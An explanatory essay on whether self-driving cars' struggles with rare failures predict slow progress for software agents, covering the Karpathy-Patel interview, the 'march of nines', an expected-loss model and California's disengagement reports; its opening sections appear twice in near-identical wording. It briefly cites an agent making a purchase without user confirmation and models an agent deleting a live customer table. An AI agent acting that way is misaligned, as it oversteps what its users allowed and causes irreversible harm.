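# Self-driving cars and software agents: which lessons about rare failures carry over

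## The comparison between self-driving cars and software agents

Self-driving cars and software agents are both AI systems that act without a person directing each step. Software agents carry out tasks by using tools such as code, databases, browsers or email. Self-driving cars have the longer history, and progress has been slow. Engineers demonstrated them in the 1980s, but forty years later people still do most of the driving. The usual explanation is the long tail, meaning the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. Many people expect software agents to have the same problem, while others think the two technologies differ too much for the history of one to predict the other.

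In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the second view to Andrej Karpathy, a prominent holder of the first. Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. He had been predicting a "decade of agents" while the industry was announcing the year of agents. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern one might hire. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, noticed that he and Karpathy defined the word differently, which explains some of the disagreement over dates.

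### Karpathy's case and Patel's objections

Karpathy dated the first demonstrations of self-driving to 1986, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was close. More than ten years later, he still would not call it finished. He told Patel that Waymo ran few cars, ran them uneconomically, and had centres full of people helping them remotely, though he admitted that he was guessing about Waymo's internals. His point about scale is also out of date. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a service well past the experimental stage.

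Karpathy came away from those years distrusting demos. In some fields a demo is easy to build but a product is very hard, and the gap is widest where failure does the most harm. He counted production software among these fields, because a mistake there can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He exempted "vibe coding", casual programming in which a person lets the AI write the code and doesn't worry much about the result.

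Patel's first objection was that software failures usually do less harm. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles, or once in seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without a mistake would be far harder to release than the ones people use. Karpathy answered with the worst case, saying that it is very easy to break an important system. Patel himself added that an agent writes code continuously, so it would produce seven years of human output in much less time. Karpathy thought software might even be the harder problem, because driving is only one of the thousands of tasks people do. His worst-case argument is a good one for a payment system, but it has little bearing on most bugs, which are ordinary ones that a test catches the same afternoon.

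Patel then suggested that the car companies had spent much of their decade on perception and common sense, which language models now supply with almost no extra work. A car, for example, would no longer need special training data to understand a person waving traffic down a side road. Putting an agent into a new line of work would then resemble taking a finished car to a new city, which is hard but takes far less than ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed, saying that the models do bring more general ability but remain fallible and have many gaps. Waymo's later experience partly supports both views. The company now uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, for scenes such as a police officer directing cars by hand at a collision, so these models do seem to provide an ability that earlier cars lacked. But Waymo also says it is impossible to find every unusual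 case on the road.

Patel and Karpathy disagreed less about response time. A car has to decide at once, using the computer it carries, and Patel guessed that this limited its models to some tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a language model has. An agent doing office work can use a much larger model and take longer. Karpathy roughly agreed, but added that anyone running such agents for huge numbers of users will also face limits on speed.

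Patel's last objection was economic. Somebody must build each extra robotaxi, while running another copy of an agent takes only computing time. Karpathy fully agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He then turned to issues surrounding the technology, such as law, insurance and public opinion. People had been disabling Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he asked what the equivalent would be for an agent. He also asked who would be the equivalent of the hidden remote worker.

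### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow part of the work the "march of nines." A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before. By this measure, a demo that works 90% of the time has taken only a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999%, even if it looks finished. *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (Gorman, 2026) applies the same rule to programming agents and explains why the percentages mislead. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points but requires cutting failures tenfold.

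Nobody in this debate has measured whether each nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy could not say whether his five years at Tesla had covered two nines or three, and Gorman appeals to the experience of people who build high-integrity software. If developers fix the most common situations first, whether the rule holds depends on how quickly the remaining situations get rarer. If each situation is 10% rarer than the one before it, every 22 fixes remove nine tenths of the remaining failures, so each nine takes the same number of fixes. But if frequency falls with the square of the rank, the hundredth situation is 10,000 times rarer than the first. The failures remaining after *n* fixes are then roughly proportional to 1/*n*, and each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last. In that case, the rule underestimates the work unless a single fix can cover a great many situations.

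A better general model may be such a fix, and something like it seems to have arrived two months after the interview. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder compared this with his October scepticism and reported his view that the models had crossed a threshold of coherence. In March he told an interviewer that he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026). In May he joined Anthropic, which makes coding agents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人*, 2026). His later enthusiasm therefore comes from an interested party, but he described the December change before he took that job.

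That is evidence against the decade-long timeline, at least for programming, but weaker evidence against the argument about nines of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks. They ran every task five times, and also reworded the instructions and injected faults. Overall reliability, which they scored separately from accuracy, rose only a little, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and almost none on open-ended research questions. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. But the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service task much less often, and their stated confidence matched their results better.

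Those tests are also too small to settle the argument about rare failures. The customer-service set had 26 usable tasks and the research set 165, so five plain runs of each task give 130 and 825 attempts per model. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would most likely not appear in either set. Rabanser and colleagues do offer an explanation of how Karpathy could hand over his programming while reliability lagged, which is that a person reviews a coding assistant's output before it takes effect. They observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

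### Strange events and new combinations of ordinary things

Some rare situations are bizarre. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, recalls in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that stop signs at naval air stations require drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. His team also once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. In both examples, one identifiable thing is missing from the training data, and developers can at least try to add it once someone notices the gap.

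Koopman's other kind of rare situation is a rare combination of familiar things, such as a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they combine. A thousand ordinary features make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Only a small share of those will matter for driving, but nobody has a list of which ones.

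This second kind of case carries over to software more readily than the jet fighters do. An agent may correctly handle old files, shared folders, and colleagues on leave separately, but still make a mistake when asked to clear out a shared folder whose untouched files belong to a colleague on leave. More data helps less here than one might expect. Koopman reports that car companies tried to collect enough data to capture every such case and, after spending a few tens of billions of dollars, concluded that there were too many.

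So the companies found ways to operate despite these rare situations. One is to avoid some of them. A car's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the places, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive itself. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists restrictions on environment, geography and time of day among their usual contents. Another way is the handoff, in which the machine passes a decision to a person or the person takes it over. In a test car, that person is a safety driver, who sits inside ready to take over. For a driverless car, it is a remote assistant, who answers the car's questions but usually doesn't steer. According to Koopman, the assistant's help is useful only if the car can detect when to ask for it and other conditions are met.

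Test programmes for self-driving cars count disengagements, a type of handoff in which the system or the safety driver switches off automated driving. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines a disengagement as an exit from autonomous mode rather than a crash, though the term is easy to misread as an accident. The paper proposes tracking software agents the same way once their logs record how much work they did as well as how often it was interrupted. The amount of work is the counterpart of miles driven, and without it a count of interruptions means very little.

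### Earlier versions of the argument

The comparison was already several years old when Karpathy and Patel discussed it. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) asked why AI had advanced so quickly with text and images while self-driving cars "seem stuck in perpetual beta mode". She answered that researchers score models on average performance, whereas a car has to match a human's worst-case performance. The best models for reading handwritten digits were right about 99.9% of the time, and the standard test of 10,000 images was too small to measure much higher accuracy. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is about one fatal error in 10 billion decisions.

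The weak point is the assumption that drivers make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. A commenter on the post, ArthurB, objected that drivers make many decisions but can correct most of the bad ones with another decision. I think most engineers would say he was right, and his objection changes what the number means.

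## The comparison between self-driving cars and software agents

Self-driving cars and software agents are both AI systems that act without a person directing each step. Software agents carry out tasks by using tools such as code, databases, browsers or email. Self-driving cars have the longer history. Engineers demonstrated them in the 1980s, but forty years later people still do most of the driving. The usual explanation is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to cause a large share of failures. Many people expect software agents to have the same problem, while others think the two technologies differ too much for the history of one to predict the other.

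Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, is one of the best-known defenders of the comparison. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case against it to him in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy had been predicting a "decade of agents", while the industry was announcing the year of agents. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern you might hire. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, noticed that he and Karpathy were using different definitions, so some of the disagreement over dates was about what "agent" means.

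### Karpathy's case and Patel's objections

Karpathy dated the first self-driving demonstrations to the 1980s, citing a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was close. More than ten years later, he still would not call it finished. He told Patel that Waymo ran few cars, ran them uneconomically, and had elaborate centres where people helped the cars remotely, though he admitted that he was guessing about Waymo's internals. His point about scale is also out of date. By August 2026 the company had passed 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

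Karpathy came away from those years distrusting demos. In some fields a demo is easy to build but the product is very hard, especially where failure does serious damage. He counted production software among these fields. A mistake there can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He exempted "vibe coding", casual programming in which a person lets the AI write the code and little depends on the result.

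Patel's first objection was that software failures usually do less harm. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles, or once in seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without a mistake would be much harder to release. Karpathy answered that, in the worst case, it is very easy to break an important system. Patel himself added that an agent writes code continuously, so it would produce seven years of human output in far less time. Karpathy thought software might even be the harder problem, because driving is only one of the thousands of tasks that people do. The worst-case argument is strong for a payment system but weak for an ordinary bug that a test catches the same afternoon.

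Patel then suggested that the car companies had spent much of their decade on perception and common sense, which language models now supply with little extra work. In his view, a model no longer needs special training data to understand a person waving traffic down a side road. Putting an agent into a new line of work would then resemble taking a finished car to a new city, which is hard but takes far less than ten years. Karpathy partly agreed, saying that the models bring more general ability but remain fallible and have many gaps. Waymo's later experience partly supports both views. The company now uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, for scenes such as a police officer directing cars by hand at a collision, so Patel seems to have identified an ability that earlier cars lacked. But Waymo also says it is impossible to find every unusual case on the road.

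A car has to decide immediately, and Patel guessed that this limited its models to tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a language model has. An agent doing office work can take longer and use a much larger model. Karpathy roughly agreed, but added that anyone serving such work at scale will also face limits on speed.

Patel's last objection was economic. Somebody has to build each extra robotaxi, while an extra copy of an agent costs little more than computing time. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He then raised surrounding issues such as law, insurance and public opinion. People had been putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars, and he asked what the equivalent would be for an agent, and who would be the equivalent of the hidden remote worker.

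### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow part of the work the "march of nines." A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each additional nine takes as much work as the one before. By this rule, a demo that works 90% of the time has taken only a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999%, even if it looks finished. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, applied the same rule to programming agents and explained that percentages mislead because going from 90% to 99% means cutting failures tenfold, though it sounds like a gain of only nine points.

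Neither Karpathy nor Gorman offers a measurement. Karpathy could not say whether his five years at Tesla had covered two nines or three, and Gorman appeals to the experience of people who build high-integrity software. Whether each nine takes equal work depends partly on how quickly situations become rarer. Suppose developers fix the most common situations first. If each situation is 10% rarer than the last, every 22 fixes remove nine tenths of the remaining failures, so each nine takes the same number of fixes. Now suppose instead that frequency falls with the square of the rank, so that the hundredth situation is 10,000 times rarer than the most common. After *n* fixes, the remaining failures shrink only about as 1/*n*, and each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last. In that case, the equal-work rule is optimistic unless a single fix can cover a great many situations.

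A better general model may be such a fix, and one seems to have arrived two months after the interview. In early 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The Decoder compared this with his October scepticism and reported his view that the models had crossed a threshold of coherence. In March he told an interviewer that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, according to Fortune (2026). In May, after this change of mind, he joined Anthropic, which makes coding agents, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). Anything he has said since then comes from an interested party.

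That is real evidence against the decade-long timeline, at least for programming, but weaker evidence against the argument about nines of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years on two sets of tasks, running every task five times, rewording the instructions and injecting faults. Overall reliability, scored separately from accuracy, rose only a little, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and almost none on open-ended assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. However, the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service task much less often, and their stated confidence matched their results better.

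Those tests are also too small to settle the argument about rare failures. The customer-service set had 26 usable tasks and the assistant set 165, so five plain runs of each give 130 and 825 attempts per model. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would most likely not appear. Rabanser and colleagues do offer an explanation of how Karpathy could hand over his programming while reliability lagged, which is that a person reviews a coding assistant's output before it takes effect. The same agent might be unacceptable if it worked without that review.

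### Strange events and new combinations of ordinary things

Some rare situations are bizarre. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, recalls in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* stop signs at naval air stations where drivers must give way to crossing jet fighters. His team also once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. In both examples, one identifiable thing is missing from the training data, and developers can at least try to add it once someone notices.

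Other rare situations are unusual combinations of familiar things. For example, a car may encounter a person with a hand on a pole that has a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is a pedestrian, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Koopman points out that any respectable training set includes people, poles and stop signs. The right action depends on how they combine, and the number of possible combinations grows fast. A thousand ordinary features make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Only a small share of those will matter for driving, but nobody has a list of them.

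The problem of new combinations carries over to software agents more readily than the example of jet fighters does. An agent may handle old files, shared folders and colleagues on leave well when each comes up separately, but still go wrong when asked to clear out a shared folder whose untouched files belong to a colleague on leave. More data helps less than one might hope. Koopman reports that car companies tried to collect enough data to capture every such case and, after spending a few tens of billions of dollars, realized there were too many.

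The companies therefore found ways to cope with rare situations. One is to avoid some of them by restricting when and where a car drives itself. A car's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the places, weather and other conditions in which it has approval to drive itself. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists restrictions on environment, geography and time of day among the usual contents. Another way is the handoff, which passes a decision from the machine to a person and can be started by either. In a test car, that person is a safety driver, who sits inside ready to take over. For a driverless car, it is a remote assistant, who responds to the car's requests for help from a distance, usually without steering. According to Koopman, the assistant can help only if the car detects that it needs help, among other conditions.

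Test programmes count one kind of handoff, the disengagement, in which the system or the safety driver switches off a test car's automated driving. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as an exit from autonomous mode rather than a crash. The paper proposes tracking software agents in the same way, once their logs record how much work they did as well as how often something interrupted it. A count of interruptions means very little without a measure of work done, the equivalent of miles driven.

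### Earlier versions of the argument

The comparison was already several years old when Karpathy and Patel discussed it. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) asked why AI had progressed so quickly with text and images while self-driving cars kept disappointing people, and proposed that researchers score models on average performance, whereas a car has to match a human's worst case. The best models for reading handwritten digits were right about 99.9% of the time, and the standard test, with 10,000 images, could hardly measure anything better. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions.

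The weak point is the assumption that drivers make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. A reader, ArthurB, objected in a comment on the post that drivers make many decisions but can correct most of the bad ones with another decision. The objection is sound, and it changes what the number means, because much of human drivers' reliability comes from recovering from errors.

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He repeated the bet about a dozen times, and lost. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is larger than it looks from outside. But he doubted that reliability would hold back other work as much. Driving is mostly easy but occasionally requires a correct snap judgment, while software engineers write tests and have time to check their work.

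In the same year, the engineer Missy Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that self-driving cars and language models fail for similar reasons, but that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you. This contrast was fair for chatbots but fits less well now that models act through tools. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, mention an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

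Karpathy used self-driving as a case study for general AI in an essay in early 2024. He told the story of the perfect Waymo ride again in a June 2025 talk, and *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records the lesson in programming terms as "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". A demo has to work only once, while a product has to work every time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a theory of slow AI progress partly on the same history. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* recounts it, a chess program could surpass every human after three hours of playing against itself, while each stage of Waymo's development had to wait for trials on real roads. Programming may be closer to chess, since a developer can run code thousands of times without leaving the lab, but running a company's accounts seems closer to driving.

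### Expected loss

These writers were often arguing about different quantities. Christiano had in mind the chance to catch an error, ArthurB the chance to recover from one, and Cummings the damage. A simple model keeps them apart:

expected loss per task = the sum, over all kinds of situation, of *f* × *u* × *c*

Here *f* is how often a task runs into that situation and the machine gets it wrong, *u* is the chance that nobody stops the error before it takes effect, and *c* is the severity of the consequences that remain after any repair. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar measure, the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which they take from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick. Splitting the probability into *f* and *u* separates the machine's own reliability from that of the people and checks around it.

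Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer records. It occasionally enters a wrong postcode and, very rarely, deletes the live table instead of a test copy.

| Situation | *f* | *u* | *c* | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a wrong postcode | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | $2 | $0.01 |
| Deletes the live table | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | $50,000 | $0.25 |

The deletion is 5,000 times rarer than the postcode error but accounts for 25 times as much of the expected loss. Eliminating every postcode error would raise the agent's success rate from 95% to 99.999% but cut the expected loss by only 4%. Koopman likewise writes about cars that risk matters more than frequency. If the company instead kept the same agent and added a good backup, so that a deletion cost $500, the expected loss from deletions would fall from 25 cents to a quarter of a cent. Achieving that hundredfold cut by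 making deletions rarer would take two nines of reliability, which is what Karpathy's team at Tesla gained in five years, by his lower guess.

Handoff to a safety driver, a remote assistant or a programmer reading an agent's code lowers *u*, provided that the person notices the error in time. Response time therefore affects *u* as well as *f*. An agent that can wait an hour for an answer gives a person time to intervene that a car at speed does not, but an agent that never waits may do all its damage before anyone looks.

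The value of *c* depends on how severe a failure is and whether it can be undone. Rollback, which restores a system to an earlier saved state, can make a deleted table a minor problem. It cannot undo a sent email, the leak of Social Security numbers in Karpathy's example, or a car collision.

Common sense lowers *f*, if Patel is right about how much of it the models have, but attackers raise *f*. In the example, the deletion happens once in 100,000 tasks because the circumstances that lead to it seldom arise by chance, but an attacker who discovers those circumstances can arrange them every time. Open-ended requests from well-meaning users also raise *f*, because they bring in situations that no developer anticipated. A robotaxi company can avoid some unfamiliar situations, for example by keeping its cars out of snow, but a company that sells a general-purpose agent invites its customers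 to ask for anything.

Copying an agent cheaply multiplies the number of tasks without changing any of the three factors. The copies also share the same flaws, so a thousand of them may make the same odd mistake in the same week, which a thousand human clerks would seldom do. An average loss per task doesn't show this risk.

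## California's disengagement reports

It takes records to estimate how often a machine goes wrong or how often somebody stops it in time. For self-driving cars, the main public record in the United States came from California, where a 2014 rule required companies to report their test cars' disengagements every year. The state abolished the requirement in April 2026. Companies can count interruptions of software agents in the same way, so the arguments over California's figures apply to agents too.

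### What the rule required

The rule covered companies with a testing permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the autonomous mode because of a detected failure in the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In a driverless test car, it meant switching off the system because the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

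Each report covered December through November. For each disengagement, a company had to give the type of road, explain the cause in plain language, and say whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. The company also had to list how many miles each car had driven itself each month. The California Department of Motor Vehicles printed the old wording of these requirements next to a proposed replacement (California DMV, 2025).

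Each company decided which events met the definition, and the phrase about what safe operation "requires" left a lot of room for judgment. A safety driver takes over in a second or so, often without knowing what the car was about to do. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explained in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that companies train these drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. He recommended Waymo's practice of replaying the scene in a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The replay might show no problem, a harmless drift out of an empty lane, or a fatal crash. Each of these counts as one disengagement in the annual total. A company could report fewer disengagements without improving its car by deciding that the harmless ones did not meet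 the definition.

The software also starts many disengagements itself. Templeton points out that modern programs constantly check themselves, and that when a check fails, other code usually handles the problem. During testing, engineers still prefer the car to hand control to the driver.

The rule did not require companies to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or tests of systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" was below that level, so Tesla did not have to report on it. The largest omission was driverless commercial service. A company needed a separate deployment permit to charge passengers, and cars operating under that permit were exempt. This exemption has some logic, since a car with no driver has nobody on board to take over. But it removed a company's most reliable driving from the statistics once the company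 began charging for rides under that permit. The Assembly's paper puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while Waymo's disengagement figure for 2025 covers only 3.3 million.

### Why Waymo's figure rose and fell

In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog compiled these figures for 2025 from the state's data.

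| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's average miles per disengagement is three times Waymo's and more than ninety times Nuro's, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns against using the reports to compare companies because they were not designed for that. Zoox's average is also based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently, the true average could plausibly be between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles. Even the low end is well above Waymo's average, so chance is a poor explanation of the gap, but easier streets or a narrower interpretation of what counts as a disengagement could explain some or all of it.

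Waymo's own figures are harder to take at face value. Its cars averaged about 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017 and 11,000 in 2018. The average rose to 13,219 in 2019, as Claims Journal reported, and to 29,945 in 2020. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, noted that 2020 was the sixth straight year of improvement. The average dropped below 8,000 in 2021 and had recovered only to about 19,000 by 2025, although Waymo had meanwhile built up a large driverless service.

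A change in what the company tests can produce such a drop even while the cars improve. Suppose a company drives 900,000 suburban miles with one disengagement every 45,000 miles, and 100,000 city miles with one every 5,000. That makes 20 disengagements in each place, and an average of 25,000 miles per disengagement. The next year, its cars can drive twice as far between disengagements in both places, so the company moves most of its testing to the city. It now drives 90,000 suburban miles with one disengagement and 910,000 city miles with 91. The average falls by more than half, to about 10,900 miles. A new vehicle with unfamiliar sensors can have the same effect.

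Readers could not tell from the annual reports whether this had happened. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but recorded mileage by car and month, so no one could use them to calculate a rate for city streets alone. The mix of testing did change from year to year. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives a statewide total of 4.5 million test miles for 2024, about an eighth of them without a driver. In 2025 companies drove more than 9 million test miles, nearly half of them without a driver.

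Even Waymo's early improvement is less certain than it appears from the annual figures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reanalysed the monthly data from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for that variation, the decline was indistinguishable from no change. Cruise, which General Motors owned, improved by about 7% a month and Pony AI by about 14%, and both trends were still distinguishable from no change after the same adjustment.

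### The companies' objections

Nearly every company that filed these reports disliked them. Waymo said in 2020 that the disengagement metric gave no relevant insight into its system, and in 2021 that its tests covered too many vehicles, software platforms and environments for one year's rate to predict real-world performance. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora and had earlier led Google's team, worried that judging a company by its disengagement rate puts pressure on its safety drivers when they make decisions in the car. A driver who hesitates to take over lowers the company's rate but makes the test more dangerous.

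Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, wrote in January 2020 that it was a "myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. The following year, Cruise nonetheless announced that it had averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020 and more than 60,000 in the second half of the year, with no reportable disengagements in the final three months. Less than three years later, it lost its driverless permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The good figures were clearly no guarantee against a severe failure later, though they don't show that Cruise hid anything in 2020.

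Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thought some of the industry's objections were valid and others "disingenuous", because the companies weren't adequately explaining their disengagements. The main defence of the reports was that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal called them the only standardized public measure of the technology in the country, and Crowe called them the best information available. Arizona and Florida had become popular places to test partly because they required no such disclosure. Around 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International quoted Consumer Watchdog as saying that crash and disengagement reports together gave the public "a window" into the technology.

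That is a good argument for publishing something, but the number doesn't measure what people thought it did. In 2020 Toyota reported a disengagement every 2.4 miles and Waymo one every 30,000. Some of that gap must reflect the quality of the cars, but it is so large that the two companies were probably also doing different things on the road, or counting differently.

A former Waymo worker's account raised more doubts. A letter to the company from Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former remote operator described having to "disengage" the system and step in about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020, and the letter calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear. One innocent explanation is that most of these interventions were responses to requests for guidance from the cars, which the rule didn't count. Another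 is that the cars were in Arizona, where Waymo already ran a small passenger service and didn't have to report to California. Either way, the official count missed most of the human help that this worker described, and companies still publish little about how often their cars need it.

### What California counts now

The DMV first proposed stricter reports. Its April 2025 draft would have required monthly reports, with the software version and the category of cause for each disengagement. It would have counted any takeover that the test driver thought appropriate, regardless of what a simulation later predicted. The only exceptions were planned tests and cars reaching the edge of their permitted area.

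After a year of comments, the department instead dropped the disengagement report. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the report "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that interested parties had warned that reporting routine events would be burdensome. It describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety. The regulator and the companies may therefore never have agreed on which events to count.

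The new regulations took effect on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* gave companies another 120 days, until late August, before the new reports became compulsory. Companies that test must now report the following every month:

- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably
- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane until somebody retrieves or drives them
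- hard braking, defined as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing by more than 5 metres per second every second for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher
- miles driven in autonomous mode

Driverless commercial service is no longer entirely exempt. California DMV (2026) requires companies with deployed cars to report stuck vehicles every quarter. The department had previously learned of such incidents from social media and the news.

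Reports of stuck cars and hard braking are an improvement because they depend much less on anybody's opinion. A car's instruments can record how sharply it braked, whether or not the safety driver was nervous. The system-failure report, however, can miss dangerous mistakes that involve no malfunction. If a car takes Koopman's construction worker, who has a hand on the stop sign, for a pedestrian and starts to drive on, every component may be working as designed, and the company could reasonably say that nothing malfunctioned. The old rule would have counted the safety driver's takeover because safety required it, but the new rule might not.

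### How many miles would show that a car is safe

People paid attention to disengagements partly because the events that matter most, such as deaths, are too rare to measure reliably. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the American rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

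Suppose that the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, with a rate *r* of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance that they drive *n* miles without a death is then approximately

*e*^(−*rn*)

The fleet needs to drive far enough that the probability of such luck is 5% or less. This requires *rn* to be at least the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. Dividing 3 by *r* gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

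This is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. The same method requires about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles. All the test driving in California in 2025 comes to about 3% of the mileage needed with no deaths, and even Waymo's 200 million driverless miles fall short of that mileage. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have about an 11% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death.

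Comparing rates of less serious events takes far fewer miles. Templeton puts human injury crashes at roughly one per 1.5 million miles, so about 4.5 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. A large robotaxi service can therefore learn a lot from its injury record long before it can learn much about deaths. However, a national average is a poor benchmark for cars that drive mostly on city streets, where speeds are lower and pedestrians more common. The software also changes along the way, so the first 100 million miles may have been driven by a version that is no longer in use.

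Disengagements are much more common than deaths, but they can stand in for deaths only if they rise and fall with the risk of a fatal crash, and California's figures never established that they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* calls the disengagement a "human-gated surrogate", meaning that it registers danger only when a person reacts. If the car does something dangerous and the safety driver doesn't notice, the count stays the same.

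### Rerunning an agent's tasks in a copy

Software agents are easier to test than cars because a company can copy its database, code and mail server, let the agent work in the copy, and discard it afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as for cars, with tasks in place of miles. The customer-records agent in the earlier example deletes the live table once in 100,000 tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that a new version does so less often takes about 300,000 runs without a deletion. If each run lasts ten minutes, a thousand copies working in parallel finish in 50 hours. The company can repeat the test whenever it changes the model, whereas no car company can repeat 275 million miles of driving after every change.

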